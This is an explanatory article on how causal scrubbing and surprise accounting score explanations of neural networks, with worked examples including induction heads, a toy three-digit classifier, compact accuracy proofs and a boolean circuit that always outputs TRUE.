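# Causal scrubbing and surprise accounting: two ways to score an explanation of a neural network

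## What is a circuit hypothesis, and what should a score for one measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network takes numbers that represent a text or an image and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce numbers that represent a prediction. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, but doesn't record what any of them is for. Researchers have to find that out by experiment, and they need a way to tell how good a proposed explanation is.

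*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, begins by arguing that the field had no general way to judge an explanation of a neural network. Researchers checked each result with ad hoc methods, so anyone who wanted to judge an explanation had to understand both it and the network in depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists incompatible metrics, missing baselines and cherry-picked examples among the field's difficulties.

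Two proposed methods score an explanation as a whole. Causal scrubbing, from Redwood Research, swaps internal values that should be interchangeable according to the explanation and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Surprise accounting, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), adds the number of bits needed to describe the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain given the explanation.

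### Activations, graphs and circuits

A network uses the same weights for every input, but the intermediate results of its calculation, called activations, vary with the input. Researchers often draw the calculation as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges carry them from one node to another.

The same network can have many such graphs. A node might be a single neuron or a whole layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each component adds its output to a running total, so a researcher can split the total into whatever terms are convenient and give each its own node. When Redwood studied a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the researchers began with a graph of five nodes, one of which combined everything they believed to be unimportant. Redrawing a graph is legitimate as long as the new graph is extensionally equivalent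 to the old one, meaning that it gives the same output on every input considered.

A circuit is the set of parts of the graph that produce some behaviour. A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which parts those are and what each of them computes.

The standard example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). A language model given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" tends to continue with "sat on the mat". It also completes repeats of arbitrary sequences, including random ones, so it cannot simply have memorised the phrase. In small models, two attention heads produce this behaviour. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. At each position it computes a query, compares it with a key at each position up to that point, and copies over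 a value from the positions where the two match well.

The mechanism runs in two steps. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies onto each word some information about the word before it, so the position of the first "sat" now carries a trace of "cat". In a later layer, the induction head takes the second "cat" as its query and finds a match at the position carrying that trace. It copies "sat" from there to the output, which makes "sat" the likelier next word. (Models actually work with tokens, which may be words or pieces of words.)

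To make this story testable, Redwood's companion post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* breaks it into separate claims about where the induction head gets its inputs. The claims are that the query comes only from the current token, the key only from the previous-token head, and the value only from the token at the matched position. By saying "only", the researcher also claims that every other route through the network is irrelevant to the behaviour. If the query also depended on the two tokens before "cat", the network would still continue the sentence correctly, but the hypothesis would be wrong.

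### Three ways to remove a part

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablation, which means overwriting its activation during a run and seeing how the output changes. They often track the effect through the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation replaces it with the value it takes on another input from the dataset.

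The choice of ablation affects what a researcher can learn from the result. Suppose a component's activation is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. Zero ablation replaces it with 0 and mean ablation replaces it with 5, neither of which the component ever produces. If performance then collapses, the reason may be that the later layers work badly on unfamiliar values, and the researcher learns little about what the component was for. Resampling supplies a 4 or a 6, which the later layers normally receive, but chooses it without regard to the current text.

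Redwood Research prefers resampling because it fits the claim researchers normally want to make, which is that an activation carries none of the information about the particular input that the behaviour depends on. They seldom mean that the network never uses the activation at all. Later layers may still need a value in the ordinary range, and resampling provides one. Causal scrubbing performs many resampling ablations at once.

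### Surprise and description length

Surprise accounting measures how unexpected an event is in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and a certain event has none. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) includes the example of an OR gate, which outputs TRUE on random inputs with probability 3/4 because only one of the four possible input pairs gives FALSE. A TRUE output therefore has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

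Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprises of independent events add up. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a total surprise of 10 bits, while ten independent events that each have probability 3/4 total a little over 4 bits.

Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down in an agreed code. It is closely related to surprise, because a good code gives short names to likely things and long names to unlikely ones. For example, the model in which Redwood studied induction has two layers of eight attention heads. Picking out one head from a layer of eight takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits, and if all eight were equally likely, the surprise of finding that head is also 3 bits. Picking out the same head from all sixteen takes 4 bits, so a length in bits means little without a fixed list of alternatives.

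Kolmogorov complexity is a well-known attempt to make description length independent of the choice of code. ARC's 2026 overview of its research defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on a fixed universal computer. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a random string has none much shorter than itself.

### Four things a score could measure

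Suppose a researcher submits the induction hypothesis for scoring. It could be good or bad in at least four respects, and being good in one doesn't guarantee being good in the others.

Redwood uses the word "faithfulness" for how accurately a hypothesis matches the "real reasons" behind a network's behaviour. A hypothesis can predict that behaviour perfectly without being faithful. For example, a giant table listing the model's next word for every possible text would predict its outputs perfectly, but would be a false account of what happens inside the model.

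A hypothesis can also be true but leave something out. The two heads may do just what Olsson and colleagues describe while several other heads contribute to the same computation. Barez and colleagues call this dimension completeness, and they warn that even when a circuit captures the main mechanism, components outside it may handle edge cases. In practice, it is hard to test whether a hypothesis is true separately from whether it is complete. Researchers often count a circuit as faithful if removing it damages the behaviour and running it alone preserves the behaviour, but the second condition largely tests completeness.

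Then there is specificity. "The second layer uses something from the first layer to continue repeated text" is true of the induction model and omits nothing, because it barely commits anyone to anything. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* treats a hypothesis as more specific when it makes more claims about the mechanism and so permits more extreme interventions. (Barez and colleagues use "specificity" differently, for whether an intervention affects the target behaviour and spares others.)

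Finally, size is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis. Size differs from specificity, because a short claim can rule out a great deal. For example, "every head in the first layer outputs zero" is short and very specific, though false. But describing a mechanism in more detail usually takes more bits, so a score that rewards detail and a score that rewards brevity will often rank two hypotheses differently.

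Other researchers break the question down differently. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal. Barez and colleagues also ask whether the finding is stable, for instance under a change of random seed, and whether people can understand and use the explanation.

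Neither method covers all of this. Causal scrubbing mainly tests faithfulness and completeness, because its swaps will usually lower performance if the hypothesis contains a false claim or misses a pathway. It tests specificity indirectly, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. Surprise accounting, unlike causal scrubbing, counts size separately, and the surprise left over indicates how much the explanation fails to cover. But it does not intervene on the network, so it relies on the explanation citing real structure in the weights or wiring that someone can check.

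### Presuming independence until someone objects

Both methods grew out of the same way of reasoning, which mathematicians use when they don't have a proof. ARC's example is the decimal digits of pi, which in 2024 it cited as widely believed, but not proven, to be evenly spread. Most people would guess that one digit in ten is a zero. Nobody has pointed out any structure that favours one digit over another, so the best guess treats the digits as uniformly random.

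Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, identify the main step in such arguments. When nothing is known about how two events A and B are related, the step is to estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B). Likewise, for two quantities X and Y, it is to estimate the average of their product, E[XY], as E[X] × E[Y]. For example, the estimated chance that two given digits of pi are both zero is 1 in 100. This estimate comes from reasoning about how the quantity arises, rather than from counting zeros in the first million digits and extrapolating. ARC calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation.

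Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that further facts can overturn it. Christiano and colleagues give an example. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If we presume independence, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1, that are both prime, and infinitely many in total. But one of any two neighbours is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For x and x + 2, parity raises the estimate instead, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise this estimate by about 30%.

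A valid proof can't be revised in this way. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, as when a stretch of numbers happens to contain fewer prime pairs than expected. The other is the possibility that somebody has overlooked a relevant fact. The probabilities in a heuristic argument don't include this second kind, which is how the argument about neighbouring primes could assign probability 1 to a false conclusion. Surprise in bits is computed from such probabilities, so it leaves out the second kind too.

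Interpretability researchers already argue this way, usually without saying so. ARC gives the example of a well-known circuit in an image network, in which a curve-detecting neuron in one layer feeds a similar neuron in a later layer. A third neuron could in principle cancel the signal. Nobody proves that no such neuron exists, but researchers consider it reasonable to assume this until someone finds one.

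Resampling an activation can break its correlation with other activations in a running network. Suppose two activations, X and Y, always agree, and each is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Their product averages 1/2. If X and Y are instead drawn from separate, randomly chosen inputs, they become independent and the average drops to 1/4, which is E[X] × E[Y]. If the network's performance also drops, the agreement mattered and the hypothesis should have included it.

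Redwood's 2022 post describes its outlook as strongly influenced by ARC's work on heuristic explanations, which helps explain the resemblance. The post also thanks Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who co-wrote the independence paper. It presents causal scrubbing as a form of defeasible reasoning, in which a later argument can lead to rejecting a hypothesis that passed.

ARC published surprise accounting in June 2024 as a way to measure the quality of a heuristic explanation, and four months later still called it "an informal framework with many missing details". The underlying theory was also unfinished. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no procedure that met all six of the basic properties they wanted from a heuristic estimator, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explored another property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its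 own errors. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's returning executive director, bases the continuing programme on two bets. The first, which the post rates as very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which it rates as less likely than not, is that finding such an explanation for a neural network is not much harder than training the network.

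## How does causal scrubbing score a hypothesis?

In causal scrubbing, a researcher writes a hypothesis in a fixed format. An algorithm then works out which activation swaps the hypothesis permits, makes them all in the same run, and measures how much worse the network performs. The researcher gets one number for the whole hypothesis and doesn't have to design a separate ablation for each claim.

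Redwood Research explains the method with a small invented network. Its input is three digits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and each input comes with a correct label, TRUE or FALSE. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three digits and pass their results to node D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether x₁ is greater than 3, B checks whether x₂ is greater than 3, and D answers TRUE if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, x₃ and C are irrelevant.

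### Writing the hypothesis down

Formally, a hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c). G is the network's computational graph, written in any form that gives the same output as the original on every possible input, including those outside the dataset. I is an interpretation graph of the simpler calculation the researcher believes the network carries out. Here its nodes are A′ ("is x₁ greater than 3?"), B′ ("is x₂ greater than 3?") and D′ ("is either true?"). The map c matches each node of I to a node of G, so A′ goes to A, B′ to B and D′ to D.

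The map must send different nodes of I to different nodes of G, and wherever I has an edge, G must have the corresponding edge. (Mathematicians call this an injective graph homomorphism.) So I has the same shape as some part of G, and the researcher is claiming that the rest of G is irrelevant. In the example, nothing in I corresponds to C, and I has no edge from x₂ to A′, so the researcher is claiming that C is irrelevant and that A makes no important use of x₂.

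G includes the calculation of the loss as well as the network, so the behaviour under study is usually that the network gets a low loss on a certain dataset. The interpretation doesn't have to do the task well. If it gives the wrong answer on some inputs, the hypothesis implies that the network gets those inputs wrong too.

### Choosing the swaps

The hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. Suppose the network is running on (5, 6, 7). If A only checks whether the first digit is greater than 3, its activation on (8, 0, 4) should work equally well, because 8 is also greater than 3. The researcher can also replace anything irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value on any input. This includes the activation of C and the copies of x₂ and x₃ that go into A.

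The algorithm works backwards from the output, drawing new inputs from the dataset. Suppose it starts from the reference input (5, 1, 7), whose label is TRUE. D′ is TRUE on this input, so to get an activation for D, the algorithm first picks at random from all the inputs on which D′ is TRUE, and gets (2, 8, 0).

To compute D, causal scrubbing needs activations for A, B and C. For A, it draws an input that agrees with (2, 8, 0) on whether x₁ is greater than 3. Since 2 is not, it might draw (3, 9, 9), whose first digit is also not greater than 3. For B, it draws an input that agrees with (2, 8, 0) on whether x₂ is greater than 3, such as (0, 6, 4). For C, any input will do, such as (7, 7, 2). The same rules apply one step further back. A takes its x₁ from (3, 9, 9), but its x₂ and x₃ come from another random input. B takes its x₂ from (0, 6, 4) and its other digits from a different random input.

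When the network runs forward, A receives a 3 and outputs FALSE, B receives a 6 and outputs TRUE, and D outputs TRUE, which matches the label. On the reference input, A would have output TRUE and B FALSE. The swaps reversed both outputs without changing D's, as they should if the hypothesis is right. The reference input supplies only its label and the conditions that the drawn inputs must meet.

The algorithm repeats this with many reference inputs and averages the losses. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account by the same team, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used 2,000 runs for each hypothesis about their bracket checker. They also proved that the procedure makes the inputs as random as the hypothesis allows.

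When a node has several irrelevant parents, the algorithm takes all their activations from one shared random input. Otherwise the score would depend on how the researcher drew the graph, because a layer would get one random input if drawn as a single node but eight if drawn as eight attention heads. A researcher can choose separate inputs instead, which makes the hypothesis more specific because it permits more swaps.

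The inputs must agree exactly on the interpreted value. This works well for yes-or-no questions, but if an activation encodes a continuous quantity, the dataset may contain few exact matches, and the algorithm does not allow swaps between values that are merely close. Chan and colleagues handle this by redrawing the graph so that the activation is the sum of an estimate, which a formula computes from the input, and a remainder, which they declare irrelevant. If the formula is poor, the remainder carries important information, and swapping it hurts performance.

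### Giving each path its own input

In the run above, A received a 3 as its first digit while C received a 7, but an ordinary network can have only one value of x₁ at a time. Treeification makes this possible by copying nodes until every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The example has nine paths, because each of the three digits goes into each of A, B and C. If all the copies receive the same input, the tree gives the same output as the original network.

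Nodes in the middle of the network may need copying too. Suppose the input is a number that feeds a node P, P feeds both Q and R, and those two feed the output. A researcher might claim that Q depends on P only for whether the number is even, and that R depends on P only for whether it is large. To test both claims at once, we give Q the activation P has on another number with the same parity, and give R the activation P has on another number in the same size category. A single node can't supply two different activations in one run, so we make two copies of P, one for Q and one for R.

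The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. A graph with ten layers of two nodes, where each node feeds both nodes in the next layer, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and one with twenty layers has over a million. The algorithm follows the paths one at a time without building the whole tree, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

The procedure is the same on a trained network. An early hypothesis about the bracket checker was that two attention heads test whether the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third tests whether the nesting depth ever goes below zero. For each run, Chan and colleagues at Redwood drew a reference sequence and four others. Each of the two counting heads got its own sequence with the same count-test result as the reference. The third head got one with the same depth-test result, and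 the rest of the network got a random one. For their most detailed hypothesis, the researchers combined up to 51 inputs in a single run, 42 of them for the third head.

Most circuit tests ablate only the parts outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that causal scrubbing also resamples activations inside the circuit. This lets the method test what a node computes as well as whether the node matters. If a researcher correctly includes node A in the circuit but is wrong about what it computes, some of the swaps at A will change the answer.

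### Turning the loss into a percentage

The average loss after scrubbing means little until there is something to compare it with. Redwood's researchers place it on a scale between two other losses:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

The intact loss is that of the unmodified network, and the shuffled loss is what results from randomly reassigning the correct labels among the network's outputs. On the bracket checker these were 0.0003 and 4.30. (In reporting their results, Chan and colleagues divide by the shuffled loss alone, which makes no visible difference when the intact loss is so small.)

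Each end of the scale corresponds to a trivial hypothesis. Treating the whole network as a single node that computes the right answer scores 100%, because the only permitted swaps are between outputs with the same label. The hypothesis that nothing matters scores 0%, because the output can come from any input, which is equivalent to shuffling the labels.

Redwood's researchers chose shuffled labels as the baseline because they want to explain why the network makes its guesses. Shuffling keeps the guesses but breaks their connection to the right answers. This baseline is easy to beat, though, since a person who knew only how common each label was could get a lower loss.

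Redwood Research did not score the three-digit network, so the figures here are an original calculation. Suppose the digits are independent and uniform from 0 to 9, the network follows its rule perfectly, and the loss is the proportion of wrong answers. Each digit is greater than 3 with probability 0.6, so the correct answer is FALSE with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and TRUE with probability 0.84. With shuffled labels, the answer and the label disagree with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.2688.

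Under the true hypothesis every permitted swap preserves the answer, so the error is zero and the score is 100%.

Now suppose a researcher claims that only x₁ matters. Scrubbing then preserves whether x₁ is greater than 3 and takes x₂ from a random input. If x₁ is greater than 3, the answer is TRUE whatever x₂ is, so the swap causes no error. If it isn't, which happens with probability 0.4, the label depends on the original x₂ and the network's answer depends on the replacement. The two disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The overall error is 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192, and the score is (0.2688 − 0.192) / 0.2688, or about 29%.

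Other mistakes give other scores:

| Hypothesis | Error after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE if x₁ > 3 or x₂ > 3 (correct) | 0 | 100% |
| TRUE if x₁ > 5 or x₂ > 3 | 0.107 | 60% |
| Only x₁ matters | 0.192 | 29% |
| TRUE if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is greater than 3 | 0.222 | 18% |
| Nothing matters | 0.269 | 0% |

With the threshold of 5, errors occur only when x₁ is at most 5 and x₂ is at most 3, which has probability 0.24. In these cases, the right answer is TRUE a third of the time, when x₁ is 4 or 5, so the label and the scrubbed answer disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Under the "exactly one" hypothesis, inputs where both digits are greater than 3 are interchangeable with inputs where neither is. Those inputs have opposite answers, so swapping them gives an error of 2 × 0.36 × 0.16 / 0.52.

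The percentage doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the researcher has understood. The "exactly one" hypothesis correctly identifies both digits and both thresholds, but scores lower than a hypothesis that ignores x₂. A positive score also doesn't mean that the scrubbed network is useful. Always answering TRUE would be wrong only 16% of the time, less often than the scrubbed network that scored 29%.

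The score can also be negative. Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct output is x, and a network computes it as 3x − 2x, using one node for each term. With squared error, the shuffled loss is 0.5. If a researcher claims that the second node is irrelevant, scrubbing takes its value from a random input. Half the time that input has a different x, and the network outputs 3 instead of 1 or −2 instead of 0. The average loss is then 2, so the score is −300%. Scrubbing can do worse than shuffling the labels because it can separate activations that normally offset each other, while shuffling leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

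A hypothesis can score above 100% when an activation makes the network perform worse. Suppose a node is active only on the inputs where it causes a mistake. If the researcher calls it irrelevant, scrubbing usually replaces its activation with one from an input where the node is inactive, so the network makes fewer mistakes.

Chan and colleagues describe the percentage as an aid for comparing losses, with little meaning as a fraction. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, went further in a comment a few months after Redwood Research published the method: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail.

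### What the score compares

At each node, the algorithm uses the interpretation only to decide which inputs count as equivalent, and never checks what value the node represents. Suppose one researcher says that A outputs TRUE when x₁ is greater than 3, and another says that A outputs TRUE when x₁ is 3 or less. They disagree about every input, but both divide the digits into 0–3 and 4–9. If the rest of their interpretations also divide the inputs in the same way, the two hypotheses allow the same swaps and get the same score.

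This is because the hypothesis's map c matches nodes to nodes but doesn't specify how to translate a value into an activation. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe that the algorithm uses the interpretation only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. Other methods change the same variable in both the network and the interpretation, then compare the results. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim than the one researchers usually have in mind, but considers that claim strong enough for a meaningful test.

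Causal scrubbing also compares only the average loss before and after scrubbing, although a stricter test could compare the full distribution of losses. Chan and colleagues object to the stricter test because a researcher would then have to explain noise. A network with random, untrained weights does nothing interesting, but explaining the particular distribution of its outputs would take a great deal of pointless detail. They add that matching the full distribution still wouldn't prove the hypothesis's claims about the network's internals.

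Very different outputs can have the same average loss. Suppose the right answer is always 0, the intact network outputs sin x, and the scrubbed network outputs cos x. Over a full cycle both have a mean squared error of 1/2, so the score is 100%, even though the outputs differ almost everywhere. This is acceptable if the aim is to explain the loss, but a researcher who wants to explain the outputs should measure the distance between the original and scrubbed outputs instead. Averaging can also hide swaps that help on some inputs and hurt on others, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* discusses.

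### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Chan and colleagues argue that filling in irrelevant activations with zeros or averages would replace the network under study with a slightly different one, and they describe three ways this can mislead.

Setting a component to its average can give later layers values they never normally receive, and those layers may work badly on them. Such values can also move the measured performance in either direction. Suppose a network predicts a number, and setting an irrelevant component to its average happens to make the prediction larger. This ablation makes the guesses worse on data where the network usually guesses too high, so the component looks useful, but it can make the network look better on data where it usually guesses too low.

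Finally, replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. Chan and colleagues imagine a network trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off components during training. The network normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes the network use M3, so performance barely changes and M2 appears to have done nothing. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input makes performance fall, because M2 still appears to be on but carries the wrong information. They concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

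Zero ablation is still used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it in its main experiments, but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and repeats the tests with mean ablation.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. The study identifies a circuit, the components of a transformer that are necessary for a particular prediction. Replacing those components with zeros, averages or resampled activations gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When the researchers kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in only 3% with resampled activations. Zeros looked better because they also delete the components that push against the prediction, which is unrelated to the circuit itself.

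Causal scrubbing is closer to the keep-only experiment, since it replaces everything the hypothesis leaves out. Resampling makes this a harsh test, because the components outside the circuit still influence the output, but in favour of predictions that suited a different text. If they can overturn the model's prediction, they carry information that matters to it, and a researcher who called them irrelevant was wrong.

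## How does surprise accounting score an explanation?

Causal scrubbing uses values from randomly chosen inputs to replace the parts of a network that are irrelevant under a hypothesis. A mathematical proof about the network can't rely on chance, so it must hold even if the unexplained parts take the worst possible values. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call this worst-case assumption "pessimal ablation" in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used their understanding of some small transformers to prove how accurate the models are. ARC funded the project, and introduced surprise accounting in a post about what such proofs can and can't do.

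### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier talk on the project, Gross objected that causal scrubbing and similar tests measure only faithfulness. A researcher could pass these tests by running the network on every input and writing down what happens. That explanation is perfectly faithful, but it is too long to be useful and gives little insight. Gross proposed measuring understanding by the length of a proof. If two proofs guarantee the same accuracy, the shorter one reflects a better understanding of the network.

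The transformers in the paper take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with one attention head. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends to each number about 3.4 times as much as to a number smaller by one, and copies what it attends to into the output.

Each proof has an argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never returns a figure above the true accuracy of any such network whose weights it is given. Running the calculation on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The record of that run makes up nearly all of the proof, so the researchers measured length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They compared 102 strategies this way.

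The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. The "cubic" proof needs only about a million cases. For example, the largest number in the input (40, 62, 3, 0) is 62. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must get this input right if it gets the simpler inputs right that keep the 62 and the final 0 but use only 40 or only 3 elsewhere. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

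Even shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately. Some also replace the table of attention scores with the simple pattern "larger numbers get more attention" and allow for the error this introduces.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
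| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 31.6% |

(At this size the last two proofs take about the same number of operations, but the treatment of attention in the last one would grow more slowly with the vocabulary.)

Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, but the quality of the interpretation also mattered. The same proof strategy gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) adopts the same standard for networks trained on tasks such as combining permutations. A more complete explanation should allow either a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

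### From worst cases to best guesses

The bounds loosen so quickly because of noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each containing a clear pattern plus a small remainder that looks random. In the network from Gross's talk, the remainder in the final product could change the gap between two scores by at most about 1.85. But finding that figure requires multiplying out the matrices, which the short proof is meant to avoid. Bounding the remainders separately and multiplying the bounds gives about 43, because the proof has to cover the case where all four remainders align in the worst way. Nothing suggests that they do, but Gross and colleagues point out in their companion post that it is hard to prove an absence of structure.

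ARC concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts could interact, including those that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Each interaction adds an error term, and bigger networks have more interactions. ARC compares this to certain cryptographic hash functions, whose outputs look random although proving that they lack structure seems infeasible.

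Later work on compact proofs has run into the same difficulty. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of many layers into a shared set of features. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of a small language model, but the errors are too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

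A heuristic explanation uses a best guess instead of the worst case. Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* by estimating a transformer's accuracy, measured as the average probability it gives to the right answer. The transformer has the same architecture as those in the proofs paper, but it takes ten different numbers instead of four, which makes checking every input impractical.

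The estimator treats each possible answer separately. Suppose the largest number is 50, so the other nine are smaller. The weights determine how the attention scores for numbers below 50 are distributed, and Wu stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the probability. The attention that the 50 receives depends on all ten scores, which the estimator treats as independent. They aren't quite independent, since the ten numbers must all be different. The estimator makes a similar assumption about the four terms that add up to each output score. This gives an estimated accuracy for inputs whose largest number is 50, and the overall figure is a weighted average over all possible answers.

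Wu estimated the trained network's accuracy as 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. This is an easy test, because almost any estimate that misses no serious fault will be close to 1. A harder test added random noise to every weight, which lowers the accuracy by varying amounts. Across 100 noisy networks, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Storing the distributions in finer bins consistently lowered the estimates, so the coarse bins may cause some of the excess.

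The cubic proof's lower bound is about 4.6 points below the true accuracy of the four-number networks. The estimates were closer but usually too high, whereas the bound is guaranteed not to exceed the true accuracy.

There is now stronger evidence that best guesses can work without running the network, though only for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights by passing an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat random sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

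### The two parts of the score

An estimate can be accurate by luck, so accuracy alone doesn't tell us how well someone understands a network. Proofs have two measures of quality, length and tightness, but these come in different units. If one proof takes twice as many operations as another and gives a bound five points tighter, there is no obvious way to say which is better. ARC's score for heuristic explanations also has two parts, but both are in bits, so we can add them:

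total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part corresponds to proof length. It depends on how many things must be true of the network for the explanation to apply, and how unlikely each was. Jacob Hilton of ARC adds that redundant facts don't count. If an explanation already accounts for the output of part of the network, checking that output in a particular case adds no surprise.

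The second part measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. It corresponds to the looseness of a bound.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC demonstrates the score on a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The same inputs go into a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven gates: four each take a pair of inputs, two combine the outputs of those four, and one combines the last two outputs. A final gate joins the two halves. Each of these 15 gates is either AND or OR, and some of the wires leading into them have a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

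Without any explanation, each output is as likely to be TRUE as FALSE, so each TRUE has a surprise of 1 bit. The total is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs, or 256 bits.

**The final OR gate.** The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. This takes 1 bit to specify, because the gate could equally have been an AND. ARC somewhat arbitrarily assumes that each gate is equally likely to be either, and that each wire is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. A TRUE from an OR gate has a surprise of only about 0.415 bits, which adds up to 106.25 bits over 256 outputs, so the total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

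**The pattern of NOT gates.** Next, we compare each wire in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. There are 15 pairs: eight leading into the first layer of gates, four into the second, two into the third and one into the final gate. In the first eight pairs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair could have been of either kind, so the pattern takes 15 bits to specify. With the bit for the final gate, the explanation now takes 16.

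Those 15 bits let us estimate how the outputs of the two halves are correlated. The first-layer gates in the top half receive exactly the opposite inputs to their counterparts in the bottom half, a correlation of −1. If one gate of a pair is an AND and the other is an OR, their outputs are opposites too. If both are ANDs, their outputs are never TRUE together, and if both are ORs, their outputs are TRUE together half the time. These two cases average out to 1/4, which is what we would expect from two unrelated outputs. We haven't yet noticed any pattern in the ANDs and ORs, so we treat differing and matching gates as equally likely, and the correlation halves on average to −0.5. The next two layers halve it again, to −0.25 and then to −0.125 at the final gate.

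If the final gate's inputs were independent, both would be FALSE with probability 0.25. The correlation reduces this to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The output is therefore TRUE with probability 0.78125, which leaves about 0.356 bits of surprise for each input, or 91.17 bits in all. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits. Including the correlation adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes just over 15 bits of the remaining surprise.

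**The pattern of all gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so noting this pattern adds 7 bits to the explanation, bringing it to 23. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the outputs of paired gates are now opposites at every layer. The two halves therefore always output opposite values, which means one of them is always TRUE, and so is the final OR. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

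| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

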